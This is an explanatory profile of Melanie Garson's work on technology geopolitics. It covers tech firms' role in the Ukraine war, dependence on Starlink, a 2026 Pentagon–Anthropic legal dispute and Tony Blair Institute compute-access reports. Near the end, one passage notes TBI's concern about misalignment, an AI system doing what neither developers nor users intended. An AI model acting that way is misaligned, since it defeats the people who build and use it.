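# Melanie Garson on AI, Geopolitical Competition and National Security

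## Who Melanie Garson is and which texts carry her views

Melanie Garson is an associate professor of international security at University College London (UCL). She studies how control over digital technology, from undersea internet cables to the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), gives governments and companies power over one another. For four years she also led work on cyber policy and the geopolitics of technology at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a not-for-profit that advises governments. During that time, TBI published papers on technology companies' role in the Ukraine war and on each country's access to computing power. Both subjects are connected to American export controls on advanced chips. Most of the TBI papers name no author, so readers looking for Garson's own views must first separate them from the institute's.

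### Career

Garson came to technology through law and mediation. Jio Institute's *Dr. Melanie Garson*, the fullest of her biographies, lists a degree in Oriental Studies at Cambridge, a master's in law and diplomacy at the Fletcher School in Massachusetts, and a doctorate at UCL. She practised as a solicitor in the disputes department of Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, an international law firm, and she is an accredited mediator. In Israel she worked for the Centre for Jewish Arab Economic Development and the Economic Cooperation Foundation.

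She has taught at UCL since 2010. Her main course, "From Cyberwarfare to Robots: The Future of Conflict in the Digital Age", dates from 2016, according to TLV Sparks' *Dr. Melanie Garson*, a speaker's biography for a technology summit. She also teaches international negotiation and tech diplomacy, and trains Treasury officials in problem-solving.

Garson set up the cyber policy function at TBI. By November 2022 she was Cyber Policy Lead and acting director of the Internet Policy Unit. The presenter, Emily McTernan, introduced her with both titles on *Global Tech Companies and the War in Ukraine* (2022), an episode of UCL Uncovering Politics, a podcast from Garson's department. By 2024 her title was Cyber Policy and Tech Geopolitics Lead, according to *Melanie Garson*, a biography MIT Technology Review published for an event that year.

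None of her biographies gives the date she left TBI, but together they narrow it down. The 2024 biography lists the post as current. MWC Barcelona's *Melanie Garson*, in a copy from 31 January 2025, gives UCL as her only post and adds that she "has also worked for four years" at TBI, which could still describe a current job. By May 2025, Cybertech Israel wrote that she "previously served" as TBI's lead. She therefore left between the 2024 event and May 2025, probably by the end of January 2025, and the four years would put her start in 2020 or 2021. A few later listings are out of date, including an advisory-council profile headed *Melanie Garson* that still gave the TBI post in August 2026.

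Garson still holds her academic post at UCL. By September 2025 she was also the Ada Lovelace Adjunct Fellow in Technology Geopolitics at the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank. According to the undated Jio Institute biography, she also directs research at ISTARI, a "global cyber collective". Tech Show London's *Melanie Garson*, written for a talk on 5 March 2026, describes her as advising leaders around the world on resilience and on the risks where technology meets geopolitics. TLV Sparks says she also contributed to the "review and challenge" of a recent British defence review.

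### The texts and their authors

Garson is on record as an author of one of the TBI papers, the Tony Blair Institute's *Disrupters and Defenders*, which came out on 10 May 2022 with no author's name on it. Six months later, McTernan introduced her as one of its authors and, at the end of the episode, named Pete Furlong as the other. Garson also spoke of what "we" had proposed in the paper.

That episode is the best single guide to her views, because in it she defends the paper's ideas in her own words against a sceptical interviewer. The transcript is rough (Starlink, the satellite internet service, appears as "Starling"), so her longer sentences need some reconstruction.

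TBI published *Software and Hard War* in the same month as the podcast, again without a named author. Garson was likely involved, since she was then running TBI's cyber policy work, but this doesn't prove she wrote it, so the paper's arguments are best credited to TBI.

The compute papers are even harder to attribute. On 1 December 2022 techUK (2022), the trade association of Britain's technology industry, ran an article about a "National Compute Index" that TBI was building. A year later TBI published Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023), with data it had commissioned from the research firm Omdia. The two texts share a phrase about "new inequalities that might be emerging in the global tech ecosystem", which suggests that the same team worked on both but doesn't identify anyone. The 2023 report's acknowledgements don't mention Garson, but they thank a "Peter Furling" for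 research, very probably her co-author Furlong with his name misspelled. The only claim to have helped write the report is in a colleague's biography, *Kevin Luca Zandermann*, on the OECD's AI website, which lists it among the publications that he "authored and contributed to".

The Tony Blair Institute published *State of Compute Access 2024* on 18 November 2024, near the end of Garson's time there or possibly after she had left. It too names no TBI author. Industry was well represented on the outside steering committees of both compute reports. Oracle, Fujitsu and the British chip designer Graphcore sat on both, and Nvidia and Microsoft joined for the second. Companies that sell computing power therefore advised on reports that urge governments to obtain more of it, which is a reason to read the recommendations with some care but not to distrust the data.

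| Date | Text | Tie to Garson | Her post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2022 | Tony Blair Institute, *Disrupters and Defenders* | Co-author with Pete Furlong, as her department's podcast states | At TBI and UCL |
| 10 November 2022 | UCL Uncovering Politics, podcast episode | Her own spoken words | TBI Cyber Policy Lead and acting director of its Internet Policy Unit; UCL |
| November 2022 | TBI, *Software and Hard War* | No named author; credit to TBI | As above |
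| 1 December 2022 | techUK, article on the planned index | No author established; describes a TBI project | As above |
| 7 December 2023 | Tony Blair Institute, *State of Compute Access* | No named author; credit to TBI | A lead at TBI; UCL |
| 18 November 2024 | Tony Blair Institute, *State of Compute Access 2024* | No named author; credit to TBI | UCL; at TBI for at least part of that year |

Compute was certainly one of her subjects at TBI, whoever drafted the reports. Several biographies list it among her fields, and ITSPmagazine's *Hurricanes, Hacktivists, & HPCs*, a podcast on "building resilience for the compute era", had her on as TBI's lead. (HPC stands for high-performance computing.)

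### Her view of technology as power

Garson starts from the internet as physical infrastructure. On the UCL Uncovering Politics episode, she described a "stack" of layers, with subsea cables at the bottom, the information people read near the top, and satellites above. Each layer has an owner who can protect, degrade or withhold it.

Garson's clearest example of ownership becoming political leverage is a country whose internet runs on Chinese-built infrastructure but whose interests do not align with China's. Such a country, she said, may feel unable to vote as it would like in technical standards bodies, or even on matters unrelated to technology, because of "how their tech infrastructure or tech supply chain is constructed". She proposed that allied countries guarantee to step in if anyone cut off its supply. A government that knows it could lose its network has reason to be careful even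 without an explicit threat. That makes the pressure hard to observe, and Garson named no country that had changed a vote because of it.

Companies hold this kind of power too. Garson argued that technology firms' uncoordinated actions in Ukraine had together "tipped the balance of power". She gave Fastly as an example of a smaller firm with such power. It stores copies of websites on servers around the world so that they load quickly, and when it fails, parts of the global internet fail too. McTernan pressed her on whether unelected companies should have such influence over a war. Garson accepted the need for regulation but also wanted partnership with the firms, since they had moved faster than governments could. She was worried about inconsistency, because chief executives had explained their choices as moral obligations, and it is "destabilising on the overall system" if each firm's involvement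 in a conflict depends on its executives' moral views. Her reply addresses unpredictability better than accountability, since a company can act consistently without being accountable to voters.

Rivalry also turns ordinary products into security matters. In Ukraine, Google switched off some of the mapping data it had built for commuters, because information on where people were sheltering could have helped Russia target them. Garson extended the point to hardware, describing the "chips war" as one of the questions that are as much about security policy as regulatory policy.

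She saw a limit to such leverage that also matters for later arguments about cutting off a rival. Many technology firms left Russia in 2022, and some went further than sanctions required. She said that if sanctions work best as "a slow turn of a screw", a mass exit could defeat their purpose, because Russia would look for replacements elsewhere, probably in China. A supplier has influence only while the customer still depends on it. She left open whether sanctions do work best that way.

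In its 2024 compute report, the Tony Blair Institute applied much the same thinking to computing power, which it called "the new benchmark of global power". It wrote of a "security dilemma" between the United States and China, the international relations term for a situation in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. These views are close to those Garson has expressed in speech, but the wording is the institute's.

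### What compute is and why AI needs it

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) defines compute as "the ability to store, process and transfer data at ...". The definition covers chips, the software that makes specialised chips usable, and the data centres that house them, including servers and cooling equipment. It includes both conventional and quantum computers, whether publicly or privately owned, so it is broader than the OECD's definition, which covers only AI compute. The World Bank has since adopted TBI's wording in one of its own reports. A drawback of this breadth is that a country with many general-purpose servers can count as having plenty of compute while lacking the chips that AI requires.

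Those chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a model, developers repeatedly feed it text or other data, measure its error, and adjust every parameter to reduce that error. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition that can run in parallel, and a GPU can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few.

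By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Two of the six operations compute the model's prediction and four compute the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would take under three weeks if they worked together without loss. After training, each user request takes additional compute.

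This is why the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) could call compute "a core dependency in building large-scale AI", alongside data and skilled labour. Better chips alone have not met the demand. In its 2024 report, the Tony Blair Institute estimated that the computation used for the largest models was growing up to fourfold a year, while AI hardware performance was doubling every 2.3 years, or rising by about 35 per cent a year. At those rates, a frontier developer needs roughly three times as much chip time each year, and has to buy more chips or run them for longer to get it.

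Physical goods on that scale give governments something to hold. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) observed that states were already using compute to govern AI, by investing in capacity at home, controlling the flow to competing countries and subsidising access for chosen sectors. (Heim also sat on the steering committees of both TBI compute reports.)

### The chip supply chain

An advanced AI chip passes through several companies before it is used. A design firm, most often Nvidia in California, lays out the circuits with specialised software. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry builds the circuits in layers on silicon discs by projecting patterns of light onto the surface and etching away unneeded material. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light and very precise machines to direct it. Other firms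 supply the memory, package it with the processor and assemble the servers. The servers then go into data centres, many of which belong to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power.

The supply chain is most concentrated in the middle. Trends Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* traces the most sophisticated chips to one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, which relies on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. No other company sells extreme ultraviolet machines. TSMC is dominant, but Samsung and Intel also manufacture close to the leading edge. Cloud computing is also concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65 per cent of the world market, according to the Tony Blair Institute's 2023 figures.

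A firm in such a position can block others because they cannot replace it quickly. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to build, and requires operating experience that cannot be gained with money alone. The firm's government has the same power because it can forbid sales.

The effect of refusing to supply a buyer depends on which part of the supply chain is withheld. A buyer who can no longer get chips can keep using the ones already installed until they wear out or become outdated. Withholding chipmaking machines doesn't affect those chips, but it limits what the buyer can make for itself years later. A cloud provider can cut off a customer anywhere the same day. American export rules have mainly restricted chips and machines, and the customers they cut off have had time to look for other suppliers or start building their own.

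## Technology companies and AI in the Ukraine war

Eleven weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Tony Blair Institute published *Disrupters and Defenders*, which Garson co-wrote. The paper argues that technology companies had already weakened the part of Russia's campaign fought over information and communications, and lists what they did at each layer of the internet.

### What the companies did

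Ukraine first had to stay online. A cyber-attack in the first days of the war hit modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, and the east of the country had relied increasingly on Russian cables since 2014. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk for access to Starlink, run by Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk responded within two days. The war's best-known private intervention also received some public money early on. Of the 5,000 terminals SpaceX eventually supplied, it donated 3,667, and the American aid agency USAID sponsored the other 1,333.

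Microsoft helped Ukrainian organisations move critical software from their own premises into the cloud. Garson said on UCL Uncovering Politics that moving government data out of the country prevented Russia from capturing it and allowed the state to keep working if something happened to its data centres.

Firms also defended these systems against attack. Just before the invasion, Microsoft discovered FoxBlade, a new type of destructive malware. By May, according to the Tony Blair Institute, Microsoft had detected and helped neutralise more than 237 operations against Ukraine by at least six state actors aligned with Russia. Google extended Project Shield, which protects websites from floods of junk traffic, to more than 150 sites run by news publishers, human-rights groups and political organisations.

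Meta set up a special operations centre where Russian and Ukrainian speakers monitored Facebook. Meta and Twitter quickly removed a deepfake video of President Zelensky surrendering. Several platforms restricted the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in Europe, and Google, Meta and Twitter limited what Russian state bodies could earn from advertising.

The firms faced a harder choice inside Russia, because Ukraine wanted the whole country cut off from the global internet. Cogent and Lumen, which carry long-distance traffic, stopped serving Russia, and the resulting congestion reached Tajikistan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, suspended its paid services but kept the free ones, arguing that the Russian government would celebrate if it left. Russia meanwhile blocked Facebook and Twitter, and many Russians turned to virtual private networks, which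 get round such blocks by routing traffic through other countries. Demand for them peaked on 14 March at 2,692 per cent above average.

### How far this shifted the balance of power

An invader gains a great deal by cutting the defender's communications, because commanders lose contact with their units and the attack stays a surprise. Russia had carried out cyber-attacks on Kyiv's energy grid in 2015 and 2016, so Ukraine and its allies expected more. Garson argued on UCL Uncovering Politics that technology companies removed much of this advantage, which let the weaker side fight on better terms than anyone had predicted. She said the companies carried out no cyber-attacks themselves and that their work was closer to "deterrence by denial", which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Since Russia was already attacking, "denial" describes their work better than "deterrence".

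In the summary of its paper, the Tony Blair Institute calls technology companies "pivotal in tipping the balance of power in the conflict". In later chapters it is more cautious, saying that hard power will decide the war, that the companies have altered "one arm of Russia's offensive capability", and that only time will show how much this has affected the fighting.

The evidence supports the weak form of the claim. The paper shows that companies did many things quickly, but a count of blocked attacks doesn't measure what those attacks would have achieved. Governments also helped. Ukraine had taken part in cyber-defence exercises sponsored by USAID, and US Cyber Command had given remote support since the eve of the invasion. Russia adapted too. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, noted in *Ukraine one year on* that the Kremlin had partly got round the ban on RT by using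 new domains and subsidiaries.

The case is strongest for Starlink, because Ukrainian troops used it every day and had no replacement. A commentary in GZERO Media's *Elon Musk's Starlink cutoff controversy* doubted that Zelensky would still be in power without Starlink and the other, mostly American, technology firms. ECFR's *The age of ego-politics* is more cautious and treats Musk's "supposedly decisive role" as an example of how easily people overestimate the technology giants.

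### Garson on decisions made under pressure

Technology companies' quick responses to the war created problems. Meta temporarily relaxed its hate-speech rules to let users call for violence against Russian soldiers and even Vladimir Putin, then narrowed the exception after Russia accused it of fuelling hatred. Garson said that by the time of the interview, only people in Ukraine could use the exception. Other decisions carried less obvious risks. Platforms that deleted violent images under their ordinary rules could have been destroying evidence of war crimes, and Clearview AI gave Ukraine free facial-recognition software for identifying dead soldiers, without clear guidelines to prevent misuse.

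On UCL Uncovering Politics, Garson described this as policy "being made on the fly" by people who had never had to take such decisions. She wanted companies to work out in advance when they would intervene, and to be open about how they decide. They would need to decide whether to act in every conflict, how to choose if not, and what to do in a civil war. Civil wars are especially awkward because a firm that backs the recognised government is taking sides among its own users.

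Garson asked for consistency both within each company and between companies, and she suggested a forum where firms could share information and divide up the work. Governments would join the conversation, partly to consider whether companies were "going too far". This gives elected governments a voice, but the board in the paper is self-regulatory, and Garson did not propose any body that could overrule a company.

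### "Intelligent power" and the gaps in advanced armies

The Tony Blair Institute's *Software and Hard War* (2022) extended the argument from the internet to the battlefield. Two months later, Garson endorsed much of the paper in *Harnessing the Power of Tech Companies for the Hyperconnected Battlefield*, a techUK article that reused several of its passages almost word for word (Furlong and Garson, 2023).

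The paper is mostly about commercial software, drones and the networks that connect them, although its subtitle refers to "Artificially Intelligent Warfare". A drone films enemy positions, software processes and shares the images, and commanders change their plans. Doing this faster than the opponent lets an army achieve more with fewer weapons, but it requires quick access to commercial technology and a reliable connection. Anyone can buy much of the equipment, and both the Russian and Ukrainian armies flew consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI.

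TBI uses "intelligent power" to mean a country's ability to draw continuously on new technology from its armed forces, companies, universities and volunteers, and join it into one working system, though the paper gives no one-line definition. TBI contrasts this with "dumb" brute force. Ukraine received equipment from many suppliers and fed it into a stable communications network. Russia depended heavily on its own technology and on Iranian drones, and was reportedly buying jammers from the online retailer AliExpress. TBI adds that transforming warfare takes production capacity, organisation and leadership as well as innovation.

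The Tony Blair Institute found gaps in even the most advanced militaries. They buy expensive hardware that takes years to produce, and they plan with too little contact with the companies developing new technology. The institute argued that the army of 2040 should develop alongside that technology instead of waiting for it. Armies also compete with other employers for skilled people, and sophisticated drones are of little use without trained pilots. Much military software contains open-source code, which anyone can inspect for weaknesses. A flaw in one such component, Log4j, affected 44 per cent of corporate networks worldwide. Armies need a second means of communication too, as the attack on Viasat an hour before the invasion showed.

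TBI's model was Israel, which has a thirtieth of America's defence budget and close ties between its military, researchers and technology companies. The paper infers the gaps from how well Ukraine did in the first nine months of the war. Ukraine's performance is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of how a British or American force would cope with the same war.

### Recommendations

The two TBI papers address states and companies in general. Furlong and Garson then put three of the recommendations to Britain by name.

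| Recommendation | Addressed to in 2022 | Put to Britain in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Form a Digital Infrastructure and Defence Alliance, whose members would fill gaps in one another's supply | Signatories of the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a US-led group of about 60 partners | Yes, with Britain bringing the signatories together |
| Adopt a clear policy for geopolitical crises and set up a crisis board of experts | Companies, with encouragement from governments | Yes, as something Britain should encourage and equip companies to do |
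| Build closer ties between the armed forces and commercial technology firms | Governments and armed forces | Yes |
| Bring technology expertise into foreign policy | Governments | No |
| Join a self-regulatory board that coordinates policy across firms | Companies | No |
| Open offices near the UN and similar institutions | Companies | No |

The call for closer ties conflicts with the papers' warning about dependence, because an army that works more closely with commercial firms will usually need them more. TBI recommended diversifying suppliers, but that only works where a second supplier exists. By TBI's own account, Ukraine could not have put an alternative to Starlink in place within a year.

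### The dispute over Starlink

When Musk offered help in February 2022, he did not promise how long it would last. Furlong and Garson warned that firms could withdraw as easily as they had joined, leaving a nation's sovereignty dependent on "the whim of an individual CEO". By then Musk had threatened to stop paying for the service.

Starlink's spending in Ukraine had reached about $80 million by October 2022, according to ECFR, although it is unclear how much of this the company paid itself. Musk wanted the Pentagon to pay the whole cost. Harvard's Belfer Center noted that neither side had published an agreement, and inferred from the continued service that the US government was paying at least part of the cost.

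Limits on use were harder to settle. SpaceX moved to restrict the use of Starlink with drones, which some commentators read as an attempt to protect the interests of Musk's car company, Tesla, in China. In 2022 Musk had also declined to enable Starlink over Crimea. The America's Future article *Elon Musk’s Refusal to Advance War Raises Questions Around Private Tech* says his refusal prevented a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol and probably made the world safer. Even if it did, a businessman had made a decision about escalation that a government would normally make.

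Garson and Furlong most feared a withdrawal, but SpaceX stayed and decided which operations its network would support. A guarantee of continued service would not have covered this, so a useful agreement would also have to define what the customer may do with the service.

The Deccan Herald reported that at least nine countries had brought up Starlink with American officials over about 18 months, and that some had questioned Musk's power over it. Few would discuss their concerns in public for fear of alienating him. Garson had described similar caution in countries that rely on Chinese-built networks, but in this case the supplier was an American company.

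### Dependence three years on

In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, a December 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues argued that reliance on private digital systems limits a state's freedom to make its own decisions. At least eighteen American technology companies were directly supporting Ukraine by February 2024. Unlike traditional arms makers, which build what an army asks for, these firms increasingly tell armies what the modern battlefield requires and then sell them the software for it. They also keep proprietary control of that software after the sale, and can use the war to advertise it as "battle-tested".

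AI has a larger place in this account than in TBI's. Companies supply programs that combine satellite images, intercepted data and social media posts to help officers find targets. Palantir, the best known of these companies, has claimed that its software is behind most targeting in Ukraine, though outsiders have verified little of this. Bienvenue and colleagues doubted that such systems let officers see through the fog of war, because the systems find statistical patterns in material that frightened or partisan people have posted. They concluded that the strategic value of these tools to Ukraine is difficult to determine. That is a problem for the claim that intelligent power wins wars, but the dependence is still real, because an army can come to rely on a tool even if nobody has measured its benefit.

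Ukraine responded by building a replacement, the Delta platform. Delta began as a digital map of the battlefield, and most of Ukraine's military now uses it, from frontline soldiers to senior commanders. In September 2024 Ukraine also banned official use of the messaging service Telegram because Russia could exploit its data. Delta goes further than anything in TBI's advice to companies, since the state controls the software. But it still needs a network to carry its data, so it only partly removes Ukraine's dependence on companies.

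### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic publicly disputed who decides how an army may use a commercial product. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude AI models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The comparison with Ukraine is this author's, not Garson's. Her texts on the war predate the dispute by three years.

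The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told Anthropic that he had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Three days later President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". McTernan had raised much the same objection with Garson in 2022.

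Two laws allow such designations, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic had no means to "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was running on military systems.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over its use in an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure it would work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront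 enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The government's best argument, which requires no suspicion of sabotage, is that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, while accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline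 its business.

Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink and no authority over SpaceX, while the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, had other suppliers and could shut the company out of defence work. During the war, SpaceX could also change where Starlink worked, whereas Anthropic's influence over a deployed model came from contract terms and earlier training.

Anthropic had done much of what Garson asked of companies. Its two restrictions had been in its written policy for the Pentagon from the start, so the government knew the company's position, but this did not settle whose decision would prevail, and the two still came into conflict. The US government could try to use the law to impose its decision, and Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic's services under the Defense Production Act. Britain can choose not to buy from an American company, but it has no comparable power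 to make one serve it, so its position is closer to Ukraine's than to the Pentagon's.

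## Measuring national computing power, and Britain's place

A government cannot tell how far it depends on foreign computing power until it knows how much it has at home. TBI began designing a way to measure this in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Earlier rankings of countries' AI strength took their hardware data from a public list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, which leaves out most commercial data centres, and TBI wanted a wider measure. The findings and advice in the two reports that followed are the institute's, not necessarily Garson's.

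### How TBI built the measure

For the 2023 report, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) had Omdia audit 55 countries on 25 indicators, grouped into seven categories. Some indicators cover machines, such as installed servers and supercomputers. Others cover what the machines need, including a steady electricity supply, subsea cables and trained staff. TBI included these because a supercomputer is of little use on an unreliable grid. It found that countries with frequent power cuts were also weak on most of the other indicators.

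TBI then sorted countries into groups. It called the United States, with 29.3 million installed servers, and China, with 15.8 million, the "global leaders". Britain was one of five "established powers", alongside Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Britain was second only to the United States in quantum computing investment and had Europe's best access to training programmes. Smaller countries such as Ireland, Singapore and Switzerland had more servers per person.

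The 2024 report covered 67 countries. The Tony Blair Institute dropped seven indicators that either duplicated others or had little influence on compute, and added four: growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, clean energy and energy independence. These changes imply a total of 22 indicators. Because the measure changed, a country could move up or down between the reports even if nothing in the country had changed. Comparing a single indicator, such as installed servers, across the two years is safer.

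The industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW), the electrical power they can draw, because power limits how many machines they can run. As of 2024, companies had announced 5,796 MW of new capacity in the United States over the following three years, against 4,141 MW in all the other countries studied except China. TBI's summary describes the American lead as capacity built in the past year, but the chapter with the figures describes it as planned. Developers delay or cancel many such projects, so the comparison is better evidence of ambition than of computing power.

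### Why Britain's server count fell

Britain's installed servers fell by about 8 per cent between the two reports, from 2.95 million to 2.7 million. Britain still ranked third in the data set for both servers and data centres that serve outside customers.

A falling count need not be bad news. Owners may be replacing many old servers with a few powerful ones, and an executive at the chip company AMD said some customers had gone from 15 servers to three. To see whether this explained the British figures, the Tony Blair Institute used what it calls the server consolidation ratio:

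consolidation ratio = forecast annual growth in server revenue (%) ÷ forecast annual growth in server units (%)

Both rates are compound averages over the next five years. If spending on servers in a country grows by 20 per cent a year and the number of servers by 2 per cent, the ratio is 10 and spending per server rises by nearly 18 per cent a year. If the number of servers grows by 6.4 per cent instead, the ratio falls to about 3.1 and spending per server rises by just under 13 per cent. A high ratio therefore suggests that a country is buying better machines rather than mostly buying more of them.

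Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands all had ratios above 10. Britain's was 3.11, so TBI thought consolidation an unlikely explanation for its lost servers. It concluded that Britain was simply building more slowly than its peers, and gave these figures for data-centre capacity installed in 2024:

| Country | New capacity (MW) |
|---|---|
| India | 428 |
| Germany | 274 |
| Japan | 189 |
| Malaysia | 185 (elsewhere in the report, 210) |
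| Finland | 161 |
| Singapore | 160 |
| United Kingdom | 127 |

The ratio is weaker evidence than TBI suggested. It is based on forecasts for the next five years, but the servers had disappeared in the previous year. It can also rank countries in the wrong order. A country with revenue growing at 31.1 per cent and units at 10 per cent would have Britain's ratio of 3.11, yet its spending per server would rise by 19 per cent a year, faster than in the example with a ratio of 10. TBI also applied the ratio inconsistently. It cited Japan's ratio of 3.75, not far above Britain's, as a sign that Japan, which had lost 200,000 servers, was probably consolidating.

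The construction figures are stronger evidence. Finland, with less than a tenth of Britain's population, added more capacity. But the figures don't show why Britain was slow. For that, TBI relied mainly on data-centre operators, who often blame the planning system and would gain from looser rules. It also cited a council that had refused a data centre because it would spoil the view from bridges over a motorway, a decision the new Labour government called "pure economic vandalism". Planning is probably part of the explanation, but TBI also reported that the British queue for new grid connections stretched to the late 2030s, and a data centre can't run without electricity, however quickly it gets planning permission.

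### What the figures leave out

Server counts become less informative as AI spreads, because one server full of AI chips can do the work of many ordinary ones. The Tony Blair Institute acknowledged this in 2024, predicting that richer countries would buy fewer but more valuable servers. Its own 2023 count of American and Chinese servers is therefore weak evidence of which country could train the larger AI model.

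The two figures for Malaysia are a smaller problem. They may measure different things, but TBI doesn't explain the gap, which equals a fifth of what Britain installed in the year. Malaysia is ahead of Japan on the higher figure and just behind it on the lower one, and Britain is last in both cases.

China was harder to measure. TBI left it out of the data-centre comparison and complained that China refused to declare new supercomputers to TOP500, the project that ranks the 500 fastest twice a year. According to The Express Tribune (2026), China stopped submitting systems in 2023 after years of American export controls.

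China submitted a machine to the TOP500 ranking again in June 2026. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen built around custom processors, first at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion calculations a second. The American machine El Capitan came second at 1.809 exaflops. The ranking uses high-precision arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. On a test that allows lower precision, El Capitan came first with 16.7 exaflops and LineShine fourth with 7.9. TOP500 took LineShine's modest gain from lower precision as a sign that it has no dedicated hardware for such work.

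Chinese computing remains opaque despite one voluntary entry. The June list had 162 American systems, 44 Japanese and only 30 Chinese, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), but these counts don't show that Japan has more computing power than China. The largest American cloud providers also keep most of their AI clusters off the list. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if they submitted those clusters. The list is therefore a poor guide to the machines companies use to build frontier AI.

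The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried a narrower method that outsiders can check. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* uses the public websites of nine large cloud providers to record where each has a "cloud region", a group of data centres sold as one location, and which types of AI chip customers can rent there. A 2023 pilot with six providers found 187 regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD members had cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The other members had none.

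Unlike TBI, the OECD does not count ordinary servers alongside AI machines. But it records only whether a type of chip is available, so a region with a hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers, so a country could build a large public machine without changing its result. TBI's approach covers more of what a country needs, but it relies on estimates from Omdia that outsiders would struggle to reproduce. Neither method shows how many AI chips are in a country and who can use them, which is probably what its government would most like to know.

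### The advice to Britain

In its 2023 report, the Tony Blair Institute repeated a proposal from its earlier paper *A New National Purpose* that Britain build a public cluster of 30,000 GPUs. It thought governments had fallen badly behind companies. Meta had bought 30 times as many H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, as the British government had bought for the AI Research Resource, its planned national facility.

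Even 30,000 GPUs would not have closed that gap, since Microsoft alone ordered 462,000 H100s and closely related H800s in 2024. The cluster makes more sense as a way to give researchers, start-ups and public services access to machines they could not afford. TBI also wanted British venture-capital firms to have preferential access, so they could offer start-ups computing time as well as money. It wanted the government to train and recruit people to run the machines.

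In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute suggested that governments speed up private building by letting ministries take over planning decisions from local authorities and by compensating residents for the disruption. Data centres could also supply waste heat to nearby homes. The model for speed was Malaysia, which had cut approval times from more than three months to as little as seven days. The institute admitted that data centres compete with other construction, since housing projects in west London had stalled for lack of electricity and water. Approving data centres faster without adding more power would make such conflicts worse.

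### Public compute on safety conditions

TBI wanted governments to ask for something in return for public compute. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, loosely define public compute as the use of government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources. In 2023 TBI proposed rewarding responsible practices with access. A year later it endorsed a condition for access, proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the think tank Common Wealth (which TBI calls "the Commonwealth"), that companies either meet safety requirements or produce something others can freely use.

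In the 2023 report, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) justified such conditions on the grounds that greater computing power could help people carry out cyber-attacks, create biological agents or spread disinformation on a large scale. Besides these forms of deliberate misuse, it cited misalignment, in which an AI system does something that neither its developers nor its users intended. TBI didn't estimate how likely any of these risks were or how much computing power each would take. The 2024 report keeps the safety conditions but doesn't repeat the list of risks.

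Conditions of this kind affect only those who need the state's computers. A university group or a start-up may accept a safety test in exchange for free computing time, but a company with hundreds of thousands of its own chips has no reason to apply. The conditions would therefore miss the largest developers, whose models are the most likely to pose the risks TBI described. TBI said that governments should create legal and regulatory mechanisms, but only for the responsible use of public infrastructure. In 2024 it noted that American and European rules use computing thresholds to decide which AI models to regulate. Such thresholds can cover more developers because they apply regardless of who owns the chips.

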